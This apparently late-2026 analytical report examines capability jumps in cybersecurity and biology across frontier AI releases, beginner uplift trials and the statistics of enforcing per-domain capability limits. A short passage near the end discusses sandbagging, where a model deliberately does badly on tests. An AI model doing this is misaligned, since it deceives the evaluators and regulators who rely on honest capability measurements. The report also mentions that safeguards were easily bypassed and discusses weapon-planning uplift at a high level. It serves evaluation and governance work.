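A steep curve can't explain a gap between two models with the same index score. Mythos 5 may have had some training in hacking that Opus 5 lacked, since Carlini and colleagues denied such training only for Mythos Preview. The gap could also come from a difference in size or pretraining.

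The published numbers need checking. The Mythos 5 card lists Opus 4.8's crash rate on OSS-Fuzz as 61.5%, while the Opus 5 card lists it as 38.5%. The two add up to exactly 100%, so one card probably gives the share of targets where the model failed. Using the wrong figure would double the apparent log-odds step from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. CyScenarioBench also has two sets of scores. Epoch AI lists 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 16.6% for Opus 4.8, while the Opus 5 card, which uses nine of the challenges, lists 47.0% and 24.4%. The choice barely matters here, because the gap between the two models is about 1 in log-odds with either set.

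### Later releases and other companies

None of Anthropic's releases after Mythos Preview clearly combines a large cyber jump with a small average step when compared with the company's best earlier model. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier. Mythos 5 gained about 2.4 index points over Mythos Preview, and most of its cyber scores rose only slightly. Its Firefox score, which rose from 71% to 88%, is a partial exception, but the institute found the two models similar. Opus 5 was worse at writing exploits.

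The size of a jump depends on whether the new model is compared with the latest release or the best one. Mythos 5 came out twelve days after Opus 4.8 and was far ahead of it in hacking. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, met or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests, but substantially beat the more recent Opus 5 on almost all of them. A limit on domain steps would have to specify the baseline. Otherwise, a company could make the same model look like a small or large step by choosing what to release before it.

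OpenAI's 2025 models come closer to the worrying pattern. Capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a change of about 2.1 in log-odds. On Epoch AI's general index, only two points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.2, which came out after Codex-Max. If Codex-Max lies between them on that index, its large gain in hacking came with a general gain of two points or less.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Codex-Max is built for long programming tasks, and its general score may differ from those of related models. The intervals on the general scores span several points. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI also counts an exercise as solved if any of twelve attempts works, which makes moderate gains in reliability look larger. If we assume that all the exercises are equally hard, the estimated success rate for a single attempt still rises from about 3% to 11%.

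In August 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity, but that judgement does not show how large the step was. Astra also made very large gains in mathematics, so the jump was probably not confined to cybersecurity.

A model's hacking ability can lag behind its general ability. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.2 on Epoch AI's general index but completed nothing on CyScenarioBench, so an estimate of its hacking ability based on the general index would have been too high.

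### Which rules would have caught Mythos Preview

A general cap of 5 AECI points per release would have delayed Mythos Preview until Anthropic had done more work, but a cap of 10 would not have. The general index was therefore a usable warning in this case. But Anthropic needed the hacking tests to know that it should give software maintainers a head start, which was the most important precaution.

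None of Anthropic's thresholds required it to withhold the model. Anthropic notes that the decision did not come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for hacking. A separate framework, which the company uses to comply with regulations, has two tiers of cyber risk. Anthropic placed Mythos 5, which was slightly stronger than Mythos Preview, in the lower tier, where models still depend on people to carry out large operations. The success rate for exploit writing therefore jumped from under 1% to 88% without any model reaching the upper tier.

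## Biology: test scores, expert comparisons and laboratory trials

Researchers can test a model's hacking ability by having it attack a copy of real software. They can't test biological weapons that way, and a model that only produces text needs people to do the laboratory work. Researchers instead test how well models answer questions about laboratory problems, how well people plan with a model's help, and how well beginners do harmless laboratory tasks with that help. By 2025, models were outscoring virologists on the questions, but the largest laboratory trial found little benefit to beginners.

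### The Virology Capabilities Test

Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), the researchers worked with 57 virologists to develop the test's 322 questions, many of which include images. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the likely cause. The virologists drew on problems from their own work and avoided questions whose answers are easy to find online.

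Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except colleagues and language models. Chow reports in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that they averaged 22.1% in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

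Marking a question right only if every statement in it is judged correctly exaggerates changes in the underlying skill. Suppose each question has five statements and a model judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. It will get 22% of the questions right. If its accuracy on each statement rises by 11 percentage points, to 85%, its score will double to 44%.

The table sets the expert comparisons from AI Frontiers beside the index scores that oaoage gives for the same models.

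| Model | AECI | Share of experts the model outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | 53% |
| o1 | 142.5 | 89% |
| o3 | 149 | 95% |

If experts' abilities follow a bell curve, virology performance rose by about 1.15 standard deviations from GPT-4o to o1 and about 0.4 from o1 to o3. Both gains were roughly 0.07 standard deviations per index point. Virology and other capabilities all improved a great deal over these releases, and there is no sign that virology improved faster than average.

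Raw scores support the same conclusion. GPT-4o beat about half of the experts, so it presumably scored close to their average of 22%. The rise to o3's 43.8% is then a change of about 1.0 in log-odds over 22 index points, or 0.05 per point. GPT-4.5, the larger pretrained model, beat GPT-4o by almost 10 percentage points on the VCT and by 10 points on the index, which is also about 0.05 in log-odds per index point. If GPT-4o scored 17%, both rates would be about 0.06, so their agreement doesn't depend on its exact score.

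A cap on the general index would therefore have caught this jump in virology, but a cap on pretraining loss would have missed it and most of o3's other gains.

One smaller release looks less even. From June to October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 26.9% to 33.6% on the VCT, while its index score rose by only about 3 points. At OpenAI's rate of VCT improvement per index point, it would have reached about 30%, and its actual gain would correspond to about 6 index points. The same upgrade produced a similar excess in coding. But with 322 questions, the difference between two VCT scores has a standard error of up to 3.6 percentage points, so chance could explain the extra 4 percentage points.

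Capability is also uneven within biology. On ProtocolQA, which asks about common laboratory procedures, o3 scored 78% and experts averaged 79%. On the harder BioLP-bench, o4-mini scored 34% and experts 38%. o3 doubled the experts' score on the VCT's virology problems but only matched them on ordinary protocols, so a biology limit based on the VCT alone could be a poor guide to the rest of the field.

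### The safeguards of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which make a model harder to misuse for weapons and its weights harder to steal. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had not required them. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had reached the capability threshold for these protections, but its policy required them for any model it had not shown to be far enough below that threshold.

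Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains why the company had lost confidence. Within a year, Claude's score on the VCT had risen from below the experts' to comfortably above it. Anthropic had also given people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher than those who had only the internet, and their plans contained far fewer critical failures. Anthropic called such trials imperfect proxies because a written plan does not test access to materials or laboratory skill.

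OpenAI made the same kind of decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI defined High capability as the ability to help a beginner cause severe biological harm. It applied the High safeguards even though it had no definitive evidence that the model met this definition.

Neither decision required a large step in average capability. Opus 4 scores about 143 on the public index, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 140 on Anthropic's own index. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the average step was probably small. However, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

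Suppose the dangerous level is 10 on some scale of biological skill, and a round of tests has a standard error of 1.5. A company that wants to be 95% sure a model is below the threshold can clear only models that score under about 7.5. A model that scores 7 passes, but its successor fails with a score of 8, although the chance that its true skill has reached 10 is only about 9%. This one-point gain changes what the company must do because it crosses the 7.5 cutoff, which a gain from 3 to 4 would not.

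The measured step includes the errors of both tests, so its standard error is about 2.1 in this example. A measured gain of 1 point is therefore consistent with no gain or with a gain of 5. When a company is unsure whether a model has reached a capability level, it can apply safeguards early, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Under a step limit, the same caution would mean treating almost every release near the threshold as a possible violation.

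Some people think companies still acted too late. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that developers were setting their thresholds so high that a real virologist, who certainly knows enough to cause harm, might fall below them. If that is right, "better than experts" is too high a threshold, and models passed the right one some time before 2025.

### Beginners with a model at a computer

A model's score measures what it can do when researchers question it directly. Zhang and colleagues tested how much of that ability a beginner can use. Over two months, ten people from non-scientific backgrounds took written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with models and with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks either with or without models. They had up to 13 hours for the longest task. The models included o3,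 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

Access to models multiplied beginners' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) and raised their average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), beginners scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, compared with 22.2% for experts. On a molecular biology test, beginners with models scored 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5%.

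The beginners did not get the full benefit of the models' ability, though. On that molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, almost twice what the beginners scored with help. People often failed to ask the right question, or overruled a model that was right. Users' results may therefore improve less than the model's score does, and users who learn to rely on the model more could improve without a new one.

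The one exception among the eight sets of tasks was a long virology exercise. The group without models scored 58% and the group with them scored 53%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had given both groups the main scientific paper, and models help less when people already have the crucial information.

Although the study was not blind and its VCT result rests on only ten people, the gap is wide enough to be good evidence of a large effect on computer-based tasks. The study also suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 were weak, since 89.6% of the people with models showed no sign of trouble getting past them.

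### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, participants taught themselves five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. They had no instructor or written procedures. Assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

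The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus used as a laboratory tool.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Access to the models made no detectable difference to the main outcome. It probably helped participants grow cells, and the assisted group succeeded at this about six days sooner. Assisted participants also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after seeing the results, the researchers estimated that access to models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

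This is the clearest example of a high test score not translating into practical uplift. Participants had access throughout to o3, which scored twice as high as the virologists on the VCT, but so few of them finished that the models' help made little visible difference.

The trial is much better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Since so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also compared just one generation of models with the internet, and nobody repeated it with GPT-4o, so it can't show whether practical uplift rose, stayed level or fell while the VCT score doubled. Anthropic's 2024 pilot can't show this either, because it had eight participants and very basic tasks, on which even the people without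 Claude did well.

Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. Four in ten participants with models never uploaded an image, although many laboratory problems are easier to show than to describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think less of them, while those without models became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

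### How scores and practical results come apart

When a task requires several skills, a large gain in one can produce a small gain overall. Suppose a beginner must find the right procedure, fix problems and carry out the physical work. With the internet alone, the chances of managing each are 80%, 50% and 10%, so the chance of managing all three is 4%. If a much better model raised the chance of fixing problems to 75%, the overall chance would rise to 6%.

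Suppose a model raises the success rate on a laboratory task from 4% to 6%. That 50% relative increase is close to the effect Hong and colleagues estimated. In a trial with 75 people in each group, we would expect about 3 successes without the model and 4 or 5 with it. Detecting the difference reliably would take more than 1,800 people in each group. A trial can therefore miss a real benefit from the model, and this is more likely when the physical work is harder.

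The same chain also allows practical ability to jump while the virology test score stays the same. If a robot or a hired laboratory raised the chance of doing the physical work from 10% to 40%, the overall chance would rise from 6% to 24%. Better use of cameras could have a similar effect for the people in Hong's trial who never showed a model their work. A saturated question test could not show a further gain anyway.

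Researchers disagree about how much protection the difficulty of physical laboratory work provides. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares conclude that models mainly help with digital tasks and that unwritten skills and physical execution remain substantial barriers. They also cite a dissenting analysis, according to which people overstate these barriers and current models can accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Hong's trial partly supports both views. More than half of the participants without models learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be much harder without a teacher, but assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder than expected.

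### Four kinds of weapon

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (July 2026) compared biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The researchers, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, gave 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science an attack scenario and asked them to write a plan. Some worked with an unreleased model, some with only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with its help. Nobody carried out the plans. Experts who did not know which plans had involved the model scored each one for accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

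The researchers decided beforehand what would count as material uplift. On at least one measure, the model had to improve both new and revised plans by at least 10% of the scale, and both improvements had to be statistically significant.

| Domain | Material uplift | Assisted plans with expert-level instruction from the model | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% |
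| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% |

Only the radiological results exceeded the threshold, and the biological results were the least worrying. Gupta and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks cannot predict such differences and that "each domain must be evaluated independently". Amazon then trained the model to address the radiological problem and updated its content filters. When the researchers repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

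The case for testing each domain separately is strong. A company that tested only biology, the domain that gets the most attention, would have missed the one result that called for action, and averaging the results from all four domains would have diluted it.

But the study tested only one model, so it can't show that radiological skill rose faster than the rest, or that it rose suddenly. Some of the difference may come from the scenarios, since the experts judged different tasks with different obstacles. The standard for finding uplift was also demanding, with about 45 people in most groups and a correction for the many measures, so "no material uplift" does not mean that the model gave no help.

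Even one domain needed several measures. In chemistry, the model did not improve the science in people's plans. When people revised an existing plan, however, it came close to the threshold for improving the practical side, such as avoiding detection. In at least one domain, the model had significant effects on both new and revised plans, but in opposite directions.

### What changed by late 2026

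The human trials have not kept pace with new models. Participants in Hong's trial finished in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored about 13 points above o3 on Anthropic's index, more than half the gap between GPT-4o and o3. The modest effect found in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what a beginner could do with a current model.

Models have also gained abilities that question-based tests don't measure. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports evidence that language-model agents can now operate specialist biology models, such as those that predict protein structure. People used to treat chatbots and specialist models as separate risks, with chatbots helping beginners and specialist models helping experts. An agent that can run specialist models gives beginners access to them, even if its own knowledge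 of virology hasn't improved.

Automation is also starting to reach physical laboratory work. Chan and colleagues describe a robotic system that grew cells about as well as people do by hand, and experiments in which a program written by o4-mini directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly. The equipment is still scarce, and no published study describes a new human pathogen designed by AI and made into a working organism. If such equipment becomes common, the largest increase in biological risk could come from laboratory automation at a time when no developer releases a new model.

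## What a limit for each domain demands of measurement

Suppose a regulator limited how much capability in any hazardous domain could rise from one model to the next. The biggest jumps would be easy to detect without statistics. For example, Mythos Preview wrote working Firefox exploits in 72% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 did so in under 1%. But near a dangerous level, a useful limit would be far smaller than that jump. To enforce it, a tester would have to measure small gains precisely and know what a gain of a given size means.

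### How many tasks a test needs

A model's score on a set of tasks is an estimate of how it would do on all the similar tasks the tester might have chosen. If the model succeeds at a proportion p of n tasks, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 40 tasks and a 50% success rate, this is 7.9 percentage points. The difference between two models' scores contains both errors, so its standard error is 11.2 points, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 times that, or about 22 points, either way. If an old model solved 50% of the 40 challenges in Cybench and a new one solved 60%, the 95% interval for the true change would run from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 32.

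The tester also has to decide on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size. With different tasks for each model, the number of tasks needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/δ²

where δ is the change to detect. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of finding a change where there is none, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. For a 5-point change from around 50%, n is about 1,570. For a 20-point change it is only 98.

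The number falls if both models attempt the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for every model, and comparing the two models task by task removes this shared variation. Several attempts at each task also help, because they average out lucky and unlucky runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that covers both:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

K is the number of attempts each model makes at each task, and σ² is the variation between attempts at the same task. ω² measures how much the gap between the two models' true success rates varies from task to task. The table assumes those success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

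| Test design | Tasks needed to detect a 5-point change |
|---|---|
| Different tasks for each model, one attempt | 1,570 |
| Same tasks, success rates correlated at 0.5, one attempt | 1,310 |
| The same, ten attempts | 370 |
| Same tasks, success rates correlated at 0.9, one attempt | 1,100 |
| The same, ten attempts | 160 |

The same tasks may well be hard for successive models from one company, so the last two rows could be realistic. In that case the tester has to write only 160 tasks, although each model must make 1,600 attempts.

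In Miller's example of a test with 198 questions, sampling ten answers to each question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. The example contains a small error, because its value for ω² fits a correlation of one third, not the half Miller states. With a correlation of one half, the two figures would be 12.9 and 6.8 points.

Repeated attempts help less when a model nearly always gets the same result on a task. Drew Nguyen and Fithian examined the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data on software tasks and found that 83% were all successes or all failures. They would have expected about 60% if the attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human. If four fifths of the variation in scores comes from differences between tasks and one fifth from luck, then with a correlation of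 0.5, ten attempts per task would reduce the number of tasks needed from about 940 to 660, a much smaller saving than in the table.

These calculations also treat every task as independent, but many tasks are variants of one another. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families. If tasks come in groups of three and results within a group are correlated at 0.5, a tester needs twice as many tasks. Miller found that allowing for grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test that asked several questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to the 40-task test, its margin of error would be between ±37 and ±55 points instead of ±22.

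### False alarms in ten domains

If a test has a 5% chance of finding a change where there is none, running it in ten domains gives a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of at least one false alarm per release, assuming the errors are independent. Testing five times during training would raise that chance to as much as 92%.

The usual remedy is a stricter standard for each domain. Allowing each test only a 0.5% chance of a false alarm brings the overall chance back to about 5%. But a test with 1,570 tasks would then detect a real 5-point gain only half the time, down from 80%. Returning to 80% would take about 2,660 tasks in every domain.

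Corrections of this kind change conclusions in practice. *evalci* (2026), which describes free software for comparing models, reanalyses a public comparison of several models. After correction, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

A tester can measure the false alarm rate instead of relying on theory. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and so should find no difference. The earlier method it adapts also used positive controls, where the researchers know there is a difference to find. A tester in a hazardous domain could likewise compare a model with itself, then with a copy given extra training in that domain. If the first comparison often set off the alarm, or the second often failed to, the test would not be fit for enforcing a limit.

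### Which end of the interval should count

A limit needs a rule for results that are consistent with both compliance and violation. Suppose the limit is a 10-point gain, the test has 40 tasks, and a new model's true gain is 15 points. If only the measured gain counts, the model passes about a third of the time. If the regulator has to prove a violation by showing that the whole confidence interval lies above 10, even a model with a true gain of 20 points is caught only about one time in seven. Both rules give developers a reason to keep their tests small.

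It would be safer to compare the upper end of the interval with the limit, so that a model passes only if the whole interval lies below it. A model that had exceeded the limit in some domain would then have at most a 2.5% chance of passing in that domain, and adding more domains would not increase that chance. The developer would also benefit from a bigger test, because a narrower interval makes it easier to pass. This resembles an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how large a difference they will tolerate and then must show that the real one is smaller. OpenAI already reasons this way about capability levels when it treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out.

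If a test has too few tasks, a model can fail it even when its true gain is within the limit. With 40 tasks, a model with no measured gain would fail a 10-point limit because the confidence interval for its gain extends to 22 points. The closer a compliant model's true gain is to the limit, the more tasks the developer needs to show that it complies.

| True gain, with a limit of 10 points | Tasks needed to pass four times in five |
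|---|---|
| 0 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 8 points | 9,800 |

A model must also pass in every domain. If it has an 80% chance in each of ten, its chance of passing all ten is 11%. A model that has gained 5 points in each domain would need about 3,160 tasks per domain to have an 80% chance of passing them all. Under this rule, testing many domains causes needless delays instead of false accusations. A regulator could let developers add tasks when the first result was unclear, but it would have to decide in advance how many times they could do so. Otherwise, a developer could keep testing until the model passed by luck.

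### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

The earlier tables address only part of the measurement problem, because even a perfectly precise score would leave open which unit the limit should use. A rise from 50% to 55% is 0.20 in log-odds, while a rise from 5% to 10% is 0.75. A 5-point limit would therefore allow the weaker model a log-odds gain almost four times as large.

Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that no current scale of AI ability has intervals that mean the same thing throughout. He distinguishes two links, one from the score to the skill the test measures, and one from that skill to the ability people care about. Even if both links are only approximate, someone who gets six sums right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not necessarily 50% better. Comparing the sizes of gains would require both links to be nearly exact.

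A capability index doesn't solve this, in Lewis's view, because its intervals come from the S-shaped curve that its designers chose. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, uses a logistic curve, which counts a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as the same gain as a rise from 95.3% to 98.2%. Under a curve based on the normal distribution, which has a similar shape, the second gain would be about 30% smaller than the first. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the data would show only which models were better, not by how much.

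Lewis also worries that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. He calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about one and a half times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Steeper tests that favour the strengths of reasoning models might make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't.

Time horizons have units that look more natural, but treating ability as proportional to minutes gives odd results. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6, so that one update would have added more ability than the whole previous history of AI. Taking logarithms avoids this conclusion but assumes that every doubling is an equal gain, which still has to be shown.

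Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. A flexible curve predicted results on unseen tasks better, and that curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a slight gain in ability multiplies the horizon several times over, so a limit that allowed the horizon to at most double with each release would block small improvements.

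Their finding is more encouraging for a step limit than Lewis's argument, because it shows that researchers can find where a unit fails and correct for it. Outside the flat region, the relationship is close to the straight line. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore track ability fairly well even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

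But Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work, that one number can describe a task's difficulty, and that human time means the same thing for every task. Lewis's main objection is to the first assumption. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the curve could be flat or steep again beyond the longest existing tasks, at about 30 hours. Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* adds that four reasonable statistical models fit the existing data equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. A regulator who used past horizons to decide how much room the next AI model needed could therefore get very different answers depending on which statistical model they chose.

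Units are even harder to compare across domains. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) estimates horizons for mathematical programming problems and treats them as summaries of one benchmark, dependent on the human comparison group and the family of tasks. A doubling of the horizon in mathematics need not be as large a gain as a doubling in hacking. Other researchers have found that the time a task takes humans predicts AI success poorly in video understanding and across a broad range of economic tasks. A horizon for biology might have the same problem.

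Some systematic errors affect measurements of steps less than measurements of levels. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Such an error could put a model on the wrong side of a fixed threshold, but it would mostly cancel out of the ratio between old and new models because it would affect both. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. However, if more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, and this error would not cancel. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check for it.

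### Orderings and fixed tasks

A limit could avoid the problem of units by ranking abilities by how dangerous they are. In hacking, the levels might be solving beginners' exercises, writing a working exploit for a known flaw, taking over an undefended network, and taking over a defended one. A developer could release a model that reached the next level only after finishing the safeguards for that level, and could not skip levels. People would have to agree that each level was more dangerous than the last, but not on how much more dangerous.

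Model rankings are more robust than the horizon estimates behind them. On the Project Euler problems, two formulas for how success falls with difficulty ranked the models very similarly, although their horizons agreed only roughly. But a ranking based on a single fitted number can still be wrong. A January note from METR (2026) explained that a model's 80% time horizon can go down when the model improves on tasks it usually fails. The fitted curve has too few parameters to fit both ends separately, so a better result at one end can shift the curve in the wrong direction at the other. A ladder should therefore depend directly on which tasks a model completes.

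Models may also reach the rungs in different orders. Mythos 5 was clearly better than Opus 5 at browser exploits, but the two did about equally well on whole simulated networks. The safest rule would count the highest rung a model reached on any test. A ladder still allows a fairly large step, since a model could go from the bottom of one rung to the top of the next in a single release. Whoever chooses the rungs would in effect set the size of the limit. They could at least put the rungs where the necessary safeguards change, which is more useful than choosing a round number on an index.

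Another option is to measure how much a new model speeds up people doing a fixed task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant had eight hours to speed up an AI training program, using either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Hours of skilled work saved are easier to interpret than points gained on an index. A regulator could choose a reference task in each domain and require that no release cut the time it takes by more than half.

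One task can't represent a domain, and testers can't ask people to carry out the most dangerous work. Testing a harmless substitute takes many participants. Even the biology trial with 153 people was too small to reliably detect a doubling in the odds of success. The METR pilot measured progress along a continuous scale, which usually needs fewer people than counting successes, so biologists might learn more by timing each stage of the work.

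### When the score changes but the skill does not

Everything so far concerns chance errors in a valid test. A score can also change, or fail to change, for reasons unrelated to the skill, and adding tasks won't fix that.

Saturation is the clearest example. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even its expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated. METR estimated that only 19 of the tasks would take people more than eight hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those 19 at least once and that the 95% interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that range covers more than 14 months of progress.

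Near saturation, measured gains also start to depend on the choice of analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. If the fix lowered a new model's horizon by 20% and left the old model's unchanged, a measured doubling would shrink to a 60% rise.

If a rule uses the upper end of the interval, a saturated test cannot show compliance. A model that solves every task could be slightly or far above the test's level, so the test sets no upper bound on its ability. The developer would have to build a harder test before the release, which is sensible but could take months.

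Weak elicitation of the earlier model is harder to notice. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives scores for the same models with and without long reasoning. Qwen-3-32b, an open model from Alibaba, scored 33% on the AIME mathematics competition without reasoning and 77% with it. A tester who ran the old model without reasoning and its successor with it could therefore record a step of more than 40 points even if the two models were identical. The best setting also differs between domains. On GAIA, a test of practical tasks for AI assistants, Qwen-3-32b scored 34% without reasoning and 26% with it.

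The obvious remedy is to retest the old model with the tools and settings used for the new one. This requires access to the old model, which outsiders may lose. When METR (2026) introduced its larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had already measured, partly because some were no longer public and others needed different software. Developers can keep their old models, and a rule could require them to do so.

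Retesting also gives a developer under a step limit an incentive to get the best possible performance out of the old model and less out of the new one. The retest shows how much training changed the model, but not how far the new model exceeds what the safeguards have already faced. To measure that, the tester should compare the new model's best score with the scores the old model had when the company approved those safeguards. A new set of tools could make this gap large even if training changed the model little.

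Refusals can also hide ability. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a set of virology questions but refuses 40% of them, whatever their difficulty. It scores 36%. If its successor could answer 80% but refuses 55%, it also scores 36%, and the test misses a 20-point gain. Shanghai AI Lab's tests of hazardous knowledge also measure refusals, which reveals the problem but doesn't remove it. Training each model not to refuse before testing it does remove it. The laboratory also tested for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Adding more tasks can't correct for sandbagging, because the model can do badly on all of them.

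Leaked test items usually inflate scores. If a model with a true success rate of 50% has seen the answers to 10% of the tasks and gets all of those right, it scores 55%, a 5-point step caused by the leak alone. Testers can keep tasks secret and replace them regularly, but the new tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones. To keep the scale fixed, testers have to give some models both sets, as Epoch AI does when it links benchmarks in its index.

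### A workable scheme

A practical scheme could start from the existing index formula and add a term for each domain:

score(m,b) = σ(α_b(C_m + r_{m,d} − D_b))

Here r_{m,d} is model m's residual in domain d, in index points. The domain step is ΔC + Δr, the general gain plus any change in the residual. Ideally, the fit would estimate C only from tests outside the hazardous domains, because a jump in hacking would otherwise raise C and make the residual look too small. The fit should also not treat large departures as a sign that a hazardous test is noisy, which the current ECI can do.

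An alarm would go off if the upper end of the interval for a domain step exceeded the limit. Suppose the limit is 8 points and a new model's hacking step is 6, made up of a general gain of 2 and a hacking residual of 4. If the standard error of the total is 1.8, the upper end is 9.5, so the developer would have to wait. With four times as many tasks, the standard error would be 0.9 and the upper end 7.8, so the same model would pass.

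The number of tasks needed to detect a gain depends heavily on the choice of test. Near a 50% score, a 2-point gain in ability raises the score by about 10 percentage points on a test with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, and by only 4 on one with WeirdML's slope of 0.08. Detecting the gain therefore takes about 360 tasks on the first test and 2,450 on the second. But steep tests cover only a narrow range of ability, so a tester would need several at different difficulties and would have to keep adding harder ones.

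A second alarm should go off when the residual is large, even if the domain step is within the limit, because a model that is far better at hacking than its general ability predicts may have had unexplained training. Neither alarm catches a small general gain that moves a model up a steep part of the curve, so a third should track success on a few tasks that directly represent the danger, such as taking over a network from start to finish.

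Testers could save effort with a short first round. With 100 tasks in each of ten domains and an alarm at a measured gain of 6 points, they would detect a true 20-point jump 98% of the time, but they would also get about two false alarms per release. If they then ran the full 1,570 tasks only in domains that set off the alarm, a release with no real gains would take about 4,100 tasks on average, compared with 15,700 for full tests in every domain. The short round would miss a 5-point gain more than half the time, so testers could not use it to enforce a strict limit. Someone would also still have to write the full test for every domain, since nobody knows beforehand which ones will be needed.

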